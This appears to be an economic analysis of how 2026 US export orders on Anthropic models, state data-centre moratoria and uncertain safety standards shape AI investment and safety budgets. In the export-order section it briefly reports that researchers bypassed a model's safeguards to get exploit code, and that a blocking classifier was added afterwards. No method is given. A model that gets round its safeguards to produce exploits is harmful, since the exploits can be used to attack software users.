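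The order was an "is informed" letter, a notice that one company needs a licence for particular transactions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. A 2018 statute lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The order went well beyond those countries and covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

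| Date in 2026 | Action | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 June | First Commerce letter | Licence needed for foreign nationals' access to both models |
| 26 June | Second Commerce letter | Certain trusted partners and their foreign staff exempt, with Anthropic's own foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | Third Commerce letter | Licence requirement withdrawn for both models, on conditions |
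| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | Fable 5 available worldwide again |

*Dates and terms from Anthropic, Mayer Brown and Spencer Fane.*

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. If they are right, a developer can't protect itself by training a slightly less capable model, because the government might act on a flaw that older models share.

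In return for its release, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and report malicious activity. In the 30 June letter, Lutnick reserved the right "to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter" and to reimpose the licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick gave no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm also notes that the commitments bind only Anthropic, so other developers learned little about what they would have to do. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

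The government's authority for the order is also in doubt. BIS had issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that companies read as excluding remote access to cloud software from export controls, and Mayer Brown notes that they were still on the BIS website. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A congressional letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), asked whether Commerce had followed the public notice process in the 2018 statute. The head of BIS later told Congress there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). A court ruling could have helped developers judge how seriously to take the threat of another order. The government probably made such a ruling less likely by withdrawing this order after 18 days.

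### UBS's case against lasting curbs

While both models were still offline, the bank UBS argued in *What tighter US frontier model rules could mean for the AI trade* that lasting restrictions could weaken developers' incentive to train more capable models, especially if new capabilities risked triggering new curbs. UBS estimated that about half of AI compute demand goes to training, so slower training could also reduce demand for chips. For instance, if developers cut training by a fifth and changed nothing else, total compute demand would fall by about a tenth.

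UBS treated this as a pessimistic scenario. It was not confident that tighter restrictions would last, because they could weaken American competitiveness, and it expected any damage to the chip industry to be marginal. It noted that Chinese models already accounted for about 61% of usage among the ten most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so this figure may exaggerate how quickly a typical business would leave an American supplier. The Chinese share had also grown before the order.

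UBS's argument depends on the word "lasting". Suppose a developer can train a much stronger model for 4 and sell it for 7, a gain of 3, or make a small improvement for 1 and sell it for 2, a gain of 1. If the government permanently restricts the stronger model, the developer can only use it internally, where it is worth 1, and so loses 3. If the probability of such a restriction is q, the stronger model gains 3 − 6q on average, so the developer should choose it unless q is above one in three.

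An 18-day suspension would matter much less. If sales are spread evenly over a year, it reduces them by about 5%, or 0.35, so the stronger model still gains 2.65 even if the suspension is certain. If rivals catch up in four months and all the sales fall in that period, the suspension reduces sales by 15%, or about 1.05. The stronger model then gains about 1.95, still nearly twice the gain from the small improvement.

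A 6% chance of a permanent restriction has the same average cost as a certain 18-day suspension at the start of a year of sales. But a company with high fixed costs could survive the suspension far more easily than the permanent restriction. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic's revenue depends largely on customer usage, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Uncertainty about the next government order could therefore matter to its lenders even if the average cost of such orders is small.

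### What Anthropic and OpenAI did next

Anthropic kept buying compute. Reports emerged in late August of its six-year deal with Nscale for about 460 megawatts at a West Virginia campus (Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026)). Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported a deal with Lambda for capacity at a 350-megawatt site under development in Texas. The deal was then valued at $35 billion. De Andres notes in *Anthropic signs $35B cloud deal with Nvidia-backed provider* (2026) that Nvidia holds the lease on that site. The site's builder had announced the 15-year lease in July, within weeks of Fable 5's return, so Nvidia was also willing to make a long commitment, even though a fall in training would hurt it badly.

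The SpaceXAI contract grew as well, from the $1.25 billion a month that Bloomberg Government reported in May to about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic's right to leave at 90 days' notice was already in the May contract, so it is not evidence that the company sought protection against another order.

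These contracts are good evidence against the idea that one sudden order would stop a leading developer from investing. They are weaker evidence about UBS's argument, because the order didn't last long enough to test the bank's bear case. Anthropic can also use the same chips for training or for serving customers, so it might still want all of this capacity even if it had become less keen to train stronger models. And with demand growing so fast, Anthropic might have signed even larger contracts without the order.

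OpenAI's response was easier to see in its release plans. In *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), an analyst had predicted a "chilling effect" in which OpenAI might think twice before shipping its next model. On 26 June, OpenAI announced that it was releasing GPT-5.6 first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. It called this a short-term step and said such oversight should not become the long-term default (NDTV Profit, *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5*, 2026). OpenAI changed how it released a finished model, which costs much less than abandoning the next training run.

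The order against Anthropic may only partly explain the timing of even this. The executive order of 2 June had already proposed letting the government see new models up to 30 days before release. Before Commerce intervened, Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected partners because of the model's hacking abilities. The order against Anthropic made it riskier to refuse a government request, but developers had other reasons to release such models in stages.

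Developers also kept releasing models. By the time Anthropic filed its prospectus, it had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released Astra. thezvi describes two more models, Wonder and Argon, as still being evaluated at that point. A developer that wanted to avoid government attention would presumably have released models more slowly, although it could also have scaled back models that were still a year or two away.

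### The cost of one order and the fear of another

Nobody has published a figure for the sales Anthropic lost in June, but a rough estimate is possible. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% on the second quarter, according to thezvi. That implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, or $127 million a day. If the two models would have raised daily sales by 20%, an 18-day suspension cost about $460 million, or around 4% of second-quarter revenue. The 20% is a guess, since Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could still use Anthropic's older models.

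Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter doesn't provide a better estimate, because the suspension had ended by then and thezvi blames the slowdown on weaker models, strong competition from OpenAI and customers' dislike of Fable 5's data-retention policy. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) shows that the warning of possible "material revenue losses" in Anthropic's prospectus concerned a different dispute. In February, the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk.

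Some effects of the order continued after the models came back. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, and said it was setting up a team to monitor reports of bypasses around the clock. Not all of its safety work was a response to the order, since the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch.

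The financial effect of fear of another order is harder to estimate. The analyst in Roytburg's article expected a repeat within about six weeks. More than three months later, Anthropic's prospectus still described a repeat only as something that could happen. A fixed 30-day government review would last longer than the 18-day suspension, but a developer could plan around it more easily than around a sudden order. The developer could schedule the review alongside its own tests, while an order might arrive on a Friday afternoon, after customers have started using the model.

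Customers may protect themselves against that possibility too. Spencer Fane advises companies to write contracts that specifically address a government-ordered suspension, and suggests that clauses requiring a second supplier may become standard. Such terms would make each developer's revenue less secure without necessarily reducing total demand for compute, since a customer that leaves Anthropic will often buy from one of its rivals.

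After the suspension, a forecaster at FutureSearch cut the estimated chance that Anthropic would price its share sale before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. The forecaster's main concern was that Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice, and that regulators might take longer to review such an unusual risk. The order ended within weeks, and Anthropic had publicly filed its prospectus by November.

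## How data-centre permits and moratoria affect investment

American states and localities control most of the permits a data centre needs, and in 2026 several stopped issuing them. Most of these pauses had an expected end, unlike the June order against Anthropic.

### What a developer has spent at each stage

A developer usually begins with an option, which gives it the right to buy or lease a site later. It then asks for a study of whether the grid can supply the site, applies for permits, signs a connection agreement and builds. Before it can operate, it needs a final approval to draw power.

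The early steps cost little compared with the finished site. The Texas Legislature requires a fee of at least $100,000 for the first grid study of a large project. A rule that Texas regulators proposed in March 2026 would also require a developer to prove that it controls the site and put up security of $50,000 per megawatt before a detailed study, according to the Compute Law Blog. An unofficial tracker, LLI Radar's *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process*, puts the costs for a 300-megawatt data centre at $300,000 for the study, $15 million for security and $15 million for a later connection fee. If the finished data centre and its chips cost, say, $10 billion, these payments would be 0.3% of the total.

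| Stage | What the developer pays for | What it could lose if a pause came next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site option | The option and some staff time | Very little |
| Grid study | $300,000 fee and $15 million security | The fee, and about 80% of the security if it withdraws |
| Permits | Engineers, lawyers and applications | That work, and any deposits it has to leave in place |
| Connection agreement | $15 million fee and direct connection costs | Most of both, since it recovers the fee only by operating |
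| Construction | Buildings and power equipment | Whatever it can't resell or reuse |
| Approval to draw power | Chips, often already on order | Earnings from idle chips |

*Costs for a 300-megawatt site under the proposed Texas rule, from LLI Radar. The order of the stages varies.*

In the two-regime example, the data centre costs 10 and is worth either 16 or 6. A developer that has spent 1 still has 9 to pay. Continuing now gains 2 on average, while waiting a year gains 3.18, so it should wait. A developer that has spent 7 has only 3 left to pay and would finish under either regime, so it has no reason to wait to learn which one applies. A permit also removes much of the uncertainty, because most pauses exempt projects that already have approval.

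The Texas grid pause was an exception because it came late in the approval process. When the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the state's grid operator, stopped giving final approvals in August, 17 large data centres and cryptocurrency sites had completed every other step (ERCOT, 2026). Their combined peak demand will be about 6.6 gigawatts over five years. A pause at that point is far more expensive than one before construction, because the owner may already have chips that it can't switch on.

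A site may also be under construction before it has all its permits. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* reports that most of Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus for Oracle and OpenAI, is under construction, but the air permit for its gas plants is pending.

### The pauses of 2026

New York's July moratorium was the first to cover a whole state, according to ITPro's *The great data center backlash threatens to disrupt the future*. In one week in September, the governors of New Hampshire, Connecticut and Oregon announced pauses or refusals.

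Texas matters more because it has by far the most planned capacity. On 3 August its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of all data centres seeking a grid connection and said none could proceed until it was complete (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). ERCOT, the operator of most of the state's grid, paused final approvals for sites of 75 megawatts or more and delayed Batch Zero, its first combined study of large connection requests. The law firm DLA Piper noted that this could disrupt developers' plans for power, equipment, construction and lease contracts (*Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit*, 2026).

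New Project Media's *Developers are stuck in financing limbo as Batch Zero process halts* reports that developers had put up $50,000 per megawatt to enter Batch Zero, and that regulators had not yet decided how much they could get back if they dropped out. A 1-gigawatt project would have had $50 million tied up. At a 10% discount rate, leaving it there for a year would cost $5 million, a minor expense for a hyperscaler but one that a small developer might struggle to finance.

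On 21 September Abbott asked the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits too. In October, campaign groups noticed that some construction permits were still being issued. The agency then suspended those permits and shut down its electronic filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. A developer that knew the policy could still be unsure whether its own application would be processed. The agency resumed permits in November, but the hold on large grid connections remained. ERCOT plans to report on the audit on 10 December, and regulators will discuss it a week later.

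By then Abbott had lost the election of 3 November. Democrats took the governorships of Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada from Republicans, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). The winners' plans differ a good deal:

- Gina Hinojosa in Texas wants to stop all new approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents.
- Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia told CBS that she would immediately sign an executive order pausing new construction (CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*).
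- Amy Acton in Ohio backs a pause for projects that don't meet conditions such as using union labour and paying all their utility costs. She hasn't said whether she would impose it by executive order.
- Deb Haaland in New Mexico has promised an order on her first day, lasting until the state adopts "robust protections".

Hinojosa can probably extend the Texas pause by herself. She will need the legislature to end tax breaks or give communities more say, as Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) explains, and Republicans still control the state Senate. But Republican senator Charles Perry filed a bill on 12 November with new rules on cooling, water reporting, grid connections and tax breaks. A majority of the Senate has signed on, and the rules would take effect on 1 September 2027 (Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*).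 Some new rules therefore look likely whichever party prevails, and the main uncertainties are their terms and the length of the pause.

None of the newly elected governors had taken office by early December, so the pauses they had promised were not yet in effect. More had happened locally, where voters decided 41 measures on data centres. The side that wanted limits won at least 36 of them, by Cleanview's count. The directly affected projects that reported a size total about 1.6 to 1.9 gigawatts.

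Hinojosa has said she doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval, which gives developers a reason to hurry. The state issued an air permit for SpaceX's planned $24 billion data centre soon after the pause ended, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The investment bank TD Cowen expects the flurry of permits to increase pressure on Hinojosa to take a firm stand (CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says*). Developers that hurry to protect their own projects may therefore contribute to stricter rules for others.

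### How much capacity is exposed

After the vote, Goldman Sachs estimated that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in US data-centre capacity. According to a passage quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Democrats Spent Year Demanding Data Center Moratoriums* (2026), a partisan account, the bank added up the planned capacity in states where Democrats are likely to restrict data centres further. Texas accounts for about 25 of those 45 percentage points. The estimate therefore measures all the capacity planned in those states, which is much more than a pause would stop.

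ICICI Bank's figure of 156 gigawatts covers Texas, Georgia and Ohio. Financial Express notes that this includes about 15 gigawatts already operating, so the planned capacity is about 141 gigawatts. Cleanview's total of 158.6 gigawatts does not confirm ICICI's figure, because it covers nine states and only planned capacity. Cleanview's figures for ICICI's three states add up to about 131 gigawatts.

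| Estimate | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 231 GW (77% of 300 GW) | Capacity announced for 2027–2030 in states with Democratic governors from January | Rystad Energy |
| 158.6 GW (41%) | Planned capacity in nine states whose governor or governor-elect backs a pause | Cleanview |
| 141 GW | Planned capacity in Texas, Georgia and Ohio | ICICI, in Financial Express |
| About 45% | Planned capacity in states likely to add restrictions | Goldman Sachs, in Freedom Bunker |
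| About 19 GW | Capacity expected in 2027–2030 that still needs approval, nationwide | Calculated from Rystad Energy |
| About 3 GW | Capacity delayed if Texas pauses permits until September 2027 | Rystad Energy |

The last two estimates are much smaller partly because developers will never build most of what they have announced. Rystad Energy expects them to add 121 of the 300 gigawatts announced for 2027–2030. Its figures imply that about two-thirds of the capacity planned for 2027–28 will arrive on schedule, but only a quarter of that planned for 2029–30.

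The Texas connection queue is even more speculative. In April it held 445.8 gigawatts of requests, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. ERCOT had received no studies for 321 gigawatts, or 72% of the total. Only 22 gigawatts had met its requirements and were awaiting approval, and 5.9 gigawatts were running. Developers can also file similar requests for several sites and build only one, so the proposed Texas rule would require them to disclose the other requests.

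Rystad Energy's estimate of 3 gigawatts of delayed capacity is more useful than the headline figures, but it depends on how quickly Texas resumes approvals. If agencies take six to eight months after the pause instead of two, the delayed capacity rises to about 7 gigawatts. If the pauses last another year, it exceeds 10. It could fall to 1.5 if developers rush to file for permits before January. Rystad Energy also assumes that developers eventually build every delayed project, so its model can't show whether a long pause would lead some developers to abandon projects. The investment adviser Gordon Johnson estimates 13 gigawatts for Texas, according to CBS News.

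The new terms for grid connections may matter more than the pauses. Data centres that sign contracts in Virginia from January will have to commit for 14 years and post as much as $1.5 million per megawatt in collateral, according to Rystad Energy. For a 300-megawatt site, that is up to $450 million, compared with $15 million of security under the proposed Texas rule. These terms raise the expected burden on developers and settle some of the uncertainty about who pays for the grid. They also make developers commit much more money before knowing whether they will have customers, which gives them more reason to wait if other rules are undecided.

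### What happened to share prices

On 4 November, the day after the election, the large cloud companies' shares rose and most chip companies' shares fell. Press reports gave conflicting figures because they took prices at different times of day. AMD was up 4.8% in early trading, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street rallies after Democrats win Congress; data centre stocks slide*, and down 1.5% in Mint's *Will tighter AI regulation slow Big Tech spending?*. It closed up 1%, helped by a strong sales forecast. The closing prices below are from Randewich and Chauhan's *Wall Street ends higher after Democrats win Congress; data center stocks tumble*.

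| Shares | Change on 4 November | Change minus the S&P 500's 1.6% rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | +6.7% | +5.1 points |
| Amazon | +6.1% | +4.5 points |
| Alphabet (Google) | +3.2% | +1.6 points |
| Meta | +1.4% | −0.2 points |
| AMD | +1.0% | −0.6 points |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −3.1% | −4.7 points |
| Applied Digital (data centres) | −6.7% | −8.3 points |
| IREN (data centres) | −11% | −12.6 points |

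In CNA's *Democrats' midterm sweep fuels $750 billion Big Tech rally*, the strategist Art Hogan argues that the hyperscalers rose because less new capacity would make their existing data centres more valuable, and because they would spend less on building. If lower spending were the main reason, Meta should have done well too, since it also spends heavily on data centres, but it did slightly worse than the market. Scarcer capacity fits slightly better, because Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out a lot of computing capacity, gained most. But this is weak evidence, since Alphabet also has a large cloud business and gained much less.

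Oil prices also fell sharply that day on hopes that the Iran war would end sooner, and many investors were relieved that the election was over. The hyperscalers had just been through several days of heavy selling. Freedom Bunker reports that the Nasdaq was down more than 5% by midday on 5 November and attributes the fall to fears about moratoria. If investors had decided that pauses were good for big technology companies, they had changed their minds by then.

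### Would a pause help the largest companies?

In a Barron's column republished by Mint, Adam Levine argues that local opposition and scarce capital could act as "arms control" for Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. The companies would have to spend less, and they would pay less for equipment and charge more for computing. This is plausible in theory. In the earlier two-developer example, neither developer would wait alone, but both would be better off if a pause stopped them both for a year.

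A state pause is unlikely to stop both developers. If only one already has a permit, it can build first and gain 3, while the other waits and gains 0.91. The pause then mainly benefits whichever company got its permits first. Developers can also build in other states, continuing the race at a somewhat higher cost.

Frontier developers that rent data centres could also lose from a pause that benefits the owners. All of OpenAI's planned data-centre projects are in states where a new governor has backed a pause, according to Cleanview. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Freedom Bunker, reported that OpenAI's leaders were discussing whether to lower expectations for next year's construction. Anthropic's contracts for years of future capacity give it some protection against higher rents, but its suppliers still need permits for new sites.

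There is little sign yet that hyperscalers will spend less. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026) reports that Capital Economics expects their spending to rise from around $800 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027. A better test of the effect of pauses will be whether hyperscalers cut plans for the most exposed sites while keeping the rest.

### The autumn credit squeeze

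Some companies had trouble raising money before the election, so a fall in building after it may have little to do with permits. CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale, three of the largest neoclouds, raised money in August and September, but by the autumn Nebius's chief executive described some sources of capital as "temporarily closed". Firmus, an Australian neocloud, withdrew its stock-market listing in October. CoreWeave's convertible bonds due in 2033, sold only in September, fell to 67 cents on the dollar. A buyer at that price who is repaid in full earns roughly 6% a year on top of the interest, so CoreWeave would probably have to pay much more to borrow again.

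Larger companies also hurried to raise money. Oracle had said in June that it would issue no more debt in 2026, but in November it sold $10 billion of notes and $10 billion of shares. Microsoft sold $25 billion of debt, its first offering since 2017, even though its operations still brought in more cash than it invested.

Investors' doubts about whether AI spending will pay off are probably much of the explanation. Regulation may have contributed, since the Texas pause began in August and polls had shown growing opposition to data centres. A lender may also refuse to fund a site that has no permit, in which case a pause would look like a credit problem in the borrower's accounts.

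A credit squeeze and a permit pause should affect different projects. A credit squeeze hurts companies with weak finances in every state, even at sites that already have permits, while a permit pause hurts any company with an unapproved site in the states concerned, even one that can pay for construction from its profits. A neocloud with weak finances and an unapproved site in Texas is exposed to both, so its delays are poor evidence of the effect of either.

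### Why OpenAI paused Stargate UK

OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a planned data-centre project, in April 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK, Citing Regulatory Uncertainty, The Investment Signal* (2026) lists high energy costs as the main reason and "regulatory issues" as an additional one in its summary of the press coverage, but treats the pause as a sign that British rules are too unpredictable. OpenAI reportedly said it would go ahead when both energy and regulatory conditions supported long-term investment, which could mean it wanted more predictable rules or just more favourable ones.

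Suppose expensive energy adds 2 to the lifetime cost of the data centre in the two-regime example. Building now would lose 1 on average, and would still lose 1 if the value were certain to be 11, so energy costs are enough to stop the developer from building now. But the project would still gain 4 under lenient rules, so regulatory uncertainty gives the developer a reason to pause it until the rules are known instead of cancelling it. If energy added more than 6, the project would lose money even under lenient rules, and the developer should cancel it.

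Hope of cheaper energy could also be a reason to pause the project rather than cancel it, so the pause alone can't show how much regulation mattered. If OpenAI resumed the project after Britain settled its rules, while energy was still expensive, that would be much better evidence that regulation had mattered. OpenAI also has an interest in blaming conditions that the government could change.

### Delayed, moved, shrunk or cancelled

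The effect on investment depends on what happens to each project, though reports often describe all the projects in a state as "at risk". A delay moves spending to a later year. The 17 finished sites in Texas are the clearest case of delay, because their owners have a strong incentive to switch them on as soon as they can. On election night, Effingham County in Georgia also postponed a decision on OpenAI's planned 3.2-gigawatt Project Camellia.

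If a developer moves a project to another state, the first state loses the investment but the national total may hardly change. Cleanview suggests Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama as possible destinations because candidates who backed moratoria lost there. Google announced a $15 billion investment in Malaysia around the time of the election, but must have planned the investment well before the result. A site that relies on a particular power connection may be hard to replace, even if land is cheap elsewhere.

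Rules with size limits may lead developers to build smaller sites. The Texas grid pause covered sites of 75 megawatts or more, so a developer could avoid it by requesting 74. In April, before the pause, ERCOT counted 157 data-centre and cryptocurrency projects between 25 and 75 megawatts, averaging about 56. If later projects cluster just below 75 megawatts, that would suggest developers shrank them to avoid the pause. Voters in Oregon, Ohio, capped data centres at 25 megawatts, which is too small for most frontier training, so a large developer would probably build elsewhere.

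As of early December, there was no well-documented case of a developer cancelling a large campus because of a statewide pause. Cancellations would be hard to interpret because so many requests are speculative. If a developer applies to build the same data centre in Texas and Oklahoma, then chooses Oklahoma, Texas records a cancelled project, but the developer's investment may not have changed.

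## How an uncertain standard changes the safety budget

A developer that doesn't know where the next data-centre pause will fall can wait or build in another state, but it has fewer ways to avoid uncertainty about a safety standard. For example, a law might require "reasonable" testing and leave a regulator or court to decide later how much was enough. The developer has to set its safety budget before it finds out. This uncertainty can raise the budget or cut it to zero, depending on how uncertain the standard is and how the penalty works.

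### Guessing the standard

The usual starting point is the model in Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). In a version for AI, a developer spends an amount x on safety, and the authorities then decide how much it should have spent. If x is too low, the developer pays a fixed penalty. It therefore minimises

x + penalty × probability that the standard exceeds x.

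Suppose the penalty is 200 and the developer thinks the standard follows a normal distribution with an average of 100. If the developer is certain the standard is 100, it spends exactly 100, which is cheaper than the penalty. If the standard deviation is 10, it spends about 120 to give itself a margin. It spends about 142 if the standard deviation is 30, and nothing if it is 80.

To see why, let z = (x − 100)/σ, the number of standard deviations by which spending exceeds the average standard. One more unit of spending costs 1 and lowers the probability of falling short by φ(z)/σ, where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. The developer keeps adding to its budget until the expected saving, penalty × φ(z)/σ, has fallen to 1. At that point

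φ(z) = σ/penalty.

At σ = 30 this gives φ(z) = 0.15, so z is about 1.4 and x is about 142. The equation also holds at z = −1.4, but there the developer would gain by moving in either direction.

At σ = 80, the condition requires the standard bell curve to reach a height of 0.4, but its peak is about 0.399, so there is no solution. Even where an extra unit of spending most improves the odds of meeting the standard, it costs 1 and reduces the expected penalty by only 0.997. The standard is so uncertain that the developer spends nothing and expects to pay the penalty.

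The collapse actually comes earlier than that. At σ = 60, the best positive budget costs the developer 190.3 in total, including the expected penalty, while spending nothing costs 190.4. With slightly more doubt, the budget drops from about 145 to zero in a single step. (The bell curve allows for impossible negative standards. Ruling them out moves the drop to about σ = 68.)

| Standard deviation | Best spending | Chance of meeting the standard | Expected total cost |
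| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 10 | 120 | 98% | 125 |
| 30 | 142 | 92% | 158 |
| 60 | 145 | 77% | 190 |
| 80 | 0 | 11% | 179 |

*Penalty of 200, average standard of 100.*

Uncertainty can increase safety spending while making compliance less likely. As the standard deviation rises from 10 to 60, spending rises by a fifth, but the chance of meeting the standard falls from 98% to 77%. The law article *Probabilistic Compliance* likewise argues that lower legal uncertainty tends to lead to more compliant positions. A researcher who looked only at budgets could wrongly conclude that uncertainty improves compliance.

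"Zero" here means nothing beyond what the developer would spend for its own reasons, such as keeping customers. Spending also depends heavily on the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 80, the developer would spend about 243.

Doubt about enforcement makes a collapse in safety spending more likely. Suppose the authorities punish only three in four shortfalls, so the expected penalty is 150. A developer that knew the standard would still spend 100. If it were sure of enforcement but uncertain about the standard, with a standard deviation of 30, it would spend 142, but with both kinds of doubt it would spend nothing.

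The June order against Anthropic resembles a large penalty attached to a very unclear standard. The safeguards Anthropic added afterwards are consistent with a developer doing more than the standard may require because it fears the penalty, though Anthropic had also promised the government some of this work.

### When a larger shortfall costs more

Under a fixed penalty, a developer that falls 1 unit short of the standard pays as much as one that falls 50 units short. If the penalty is instead m for each unit of shortfall, an extra unit of spending saves m whenever the standard turns out to be higher than x, so the developer spends until the probability of falling short is 1/m.

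If m is 4, the developer accepts a 25% chance of falling short of the standard. It spends about 107 at a standard deviation of 10, 120 at 30 and 154 at 80. If m is 1.25, it accepts an 80% chance of falling short and spends about 92, 75 and 33 at the same standard deviations. If m is 2, it spends 100 however uncertain the standard is. Spending does not collapse suddenly, because each extra unit still saves the developer money even when it is far below the standard.

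*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, an earlier working paper by Calfee and Craswell (1985), compares two ways of setting damages. If a court charges only for the extra harm the shortfall caused, uncertainty leads to too little care, because the defendant sometimes escapes paying. The traditional remedy is to divide the damages by the probability of punishment. This works in the example, where a developer that spends 100 falls short half the time. Doubling the damages keeps its spending at 100.

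The same remedy, multiplying the damages, could make a defendant far too careful if the court charges for all the harm once the defendant has fallen short. Even without the multiplier, a tiny shortfall then leads to large damages, so the defendant has a reason to be more careful than the law intends. Calfee and Craswell also show that risk aversion strengthens this tendency.

An AI developer's response to unclear liability law depends partly on whether a careless party must also pay for harm that proper care wouldn't have prevented, a technical question raised in FindLaw's discussion of legal error. Even under the EU's strict-liability directive, courts may disagree about what makes an AI system defective. Developers would then face an uncertain standard again, and falling just short of it could be expensive.

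### General work and rule-specific work

The model treats safety spending as a single amount, but some safety work, such as building reporting software around one state's definition of an incident, is tied to one rule's wording. Most testing of AI systems for dangerous abilities, and most work to protect their weights from theft, is useful under any likely rule.

Suppose Congress will choose between two audit rules in a year, with equal odds. Software written for the first rule costs 6 and saves 10 if that rule passes, and nothing otherwise. Building it now loses 1 on average. Waiting, and building it only if the first rule passes, gains 1.8 on average (0.5 × 4 ÷ 1.1, at a 10% discount rate). Better testing also costs 6 but saves 7 under either rule, so it gains 1 if done now, or 0.9 if delayed a year.

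The developer should therefore start the testing and delay the software, because waiting has the same option value for the software as for a data centre. If it knew the first rule would pass, it would do both now. Currently, a developer has good reason to delay hiring an auditor whose certificate only one state accepts, because the FRONTIER Act may override that state's audit requirement.

An uncertain standard may shift the safety budget towards work that prevents harm and away from paperwork. But a developer can't always wait for the final text. If compliance takes a year to prepare and the rule takes effect immediately, waiting means breaking the law. Work that looks general may also turn out to be specific if lawmakers focus on a different danger. For instance, a developer may have spent its budget preventing misuse by hackers, while the law mostly concerns loss of control over AI.

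### Self-regulation to keep a rule away

So far the developer has taken the chance of regulation as given, but it could also spend on safety to change that chance. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that cut pollution voluntarily so that consumers won't demand stricter rules. The firms first choose how much to cut, and consumers see the cuts before deciding whether organising is worth the cost. If consumers organise, both sides lobby the government, which sets a rule.

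For example, suppose a strict AI rule would be worth 10 to the public and cost developers 12, and the public could win it with a campaign that costs 4. Developers could instead adopt a voluntary programme that costs them 5 and is worth 6.5 to the public. A campaign would then gain the public only another 3.5, which is less than the 4 it costs, so the public would not campaign and developers would save 7 by avoiding the rule.

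If a campaign cost only 1, the programme would have to be worth more than 9 to the public, and such a programme might cost developers nearly as much as the rule. If a campaign cost 11, nobody would organise one and developers would have no reason to act. Developers therefore regulate themselves in this way when the threat is moderate. The 1998 working paper by Maxwell and colleagues adds that firms can prevent a rule in more cases if they coordinate.

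The firms in that model know what a campaign would cost. If the developers in the example thought that costs of 1 and 4 were equally likely, the same programme would fail half the time. Assuming the programme counted towards compliance with the rule, they would pay 5 if it worked and 12 if it failed, or 8.5 on average. That is still less than the 12 they would pay by doing nothing, or the, say, 10 they would pay for a programme generous enough to work in both cases. Uncertainty about the cost of a campaign can therefore make modest self-regulation less reliable but still worthwhile.

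Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 toxic chemicals that were unregulated at the time. US releases of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases, even after the researchers allowed for the possibility that pollution leads people to join. But companies also had to publish their releases from 1987 onward. Maxwell and colleagues think publication made regulation a more serious threat, though it may instead have embarrassed companies into acting.

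In this model, successful self-regulation leaves both firms and consumers better off than a lobbying fight would, under certain assumptions about how lobbying works. It may also leave pollution further from the best level for society. When lobbying is expensive, consumers can reasonably settle for less than they want, and an AI developer could benefit from that too.

Experiments in environmental policy suggest the tactic can work. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports that fairly modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

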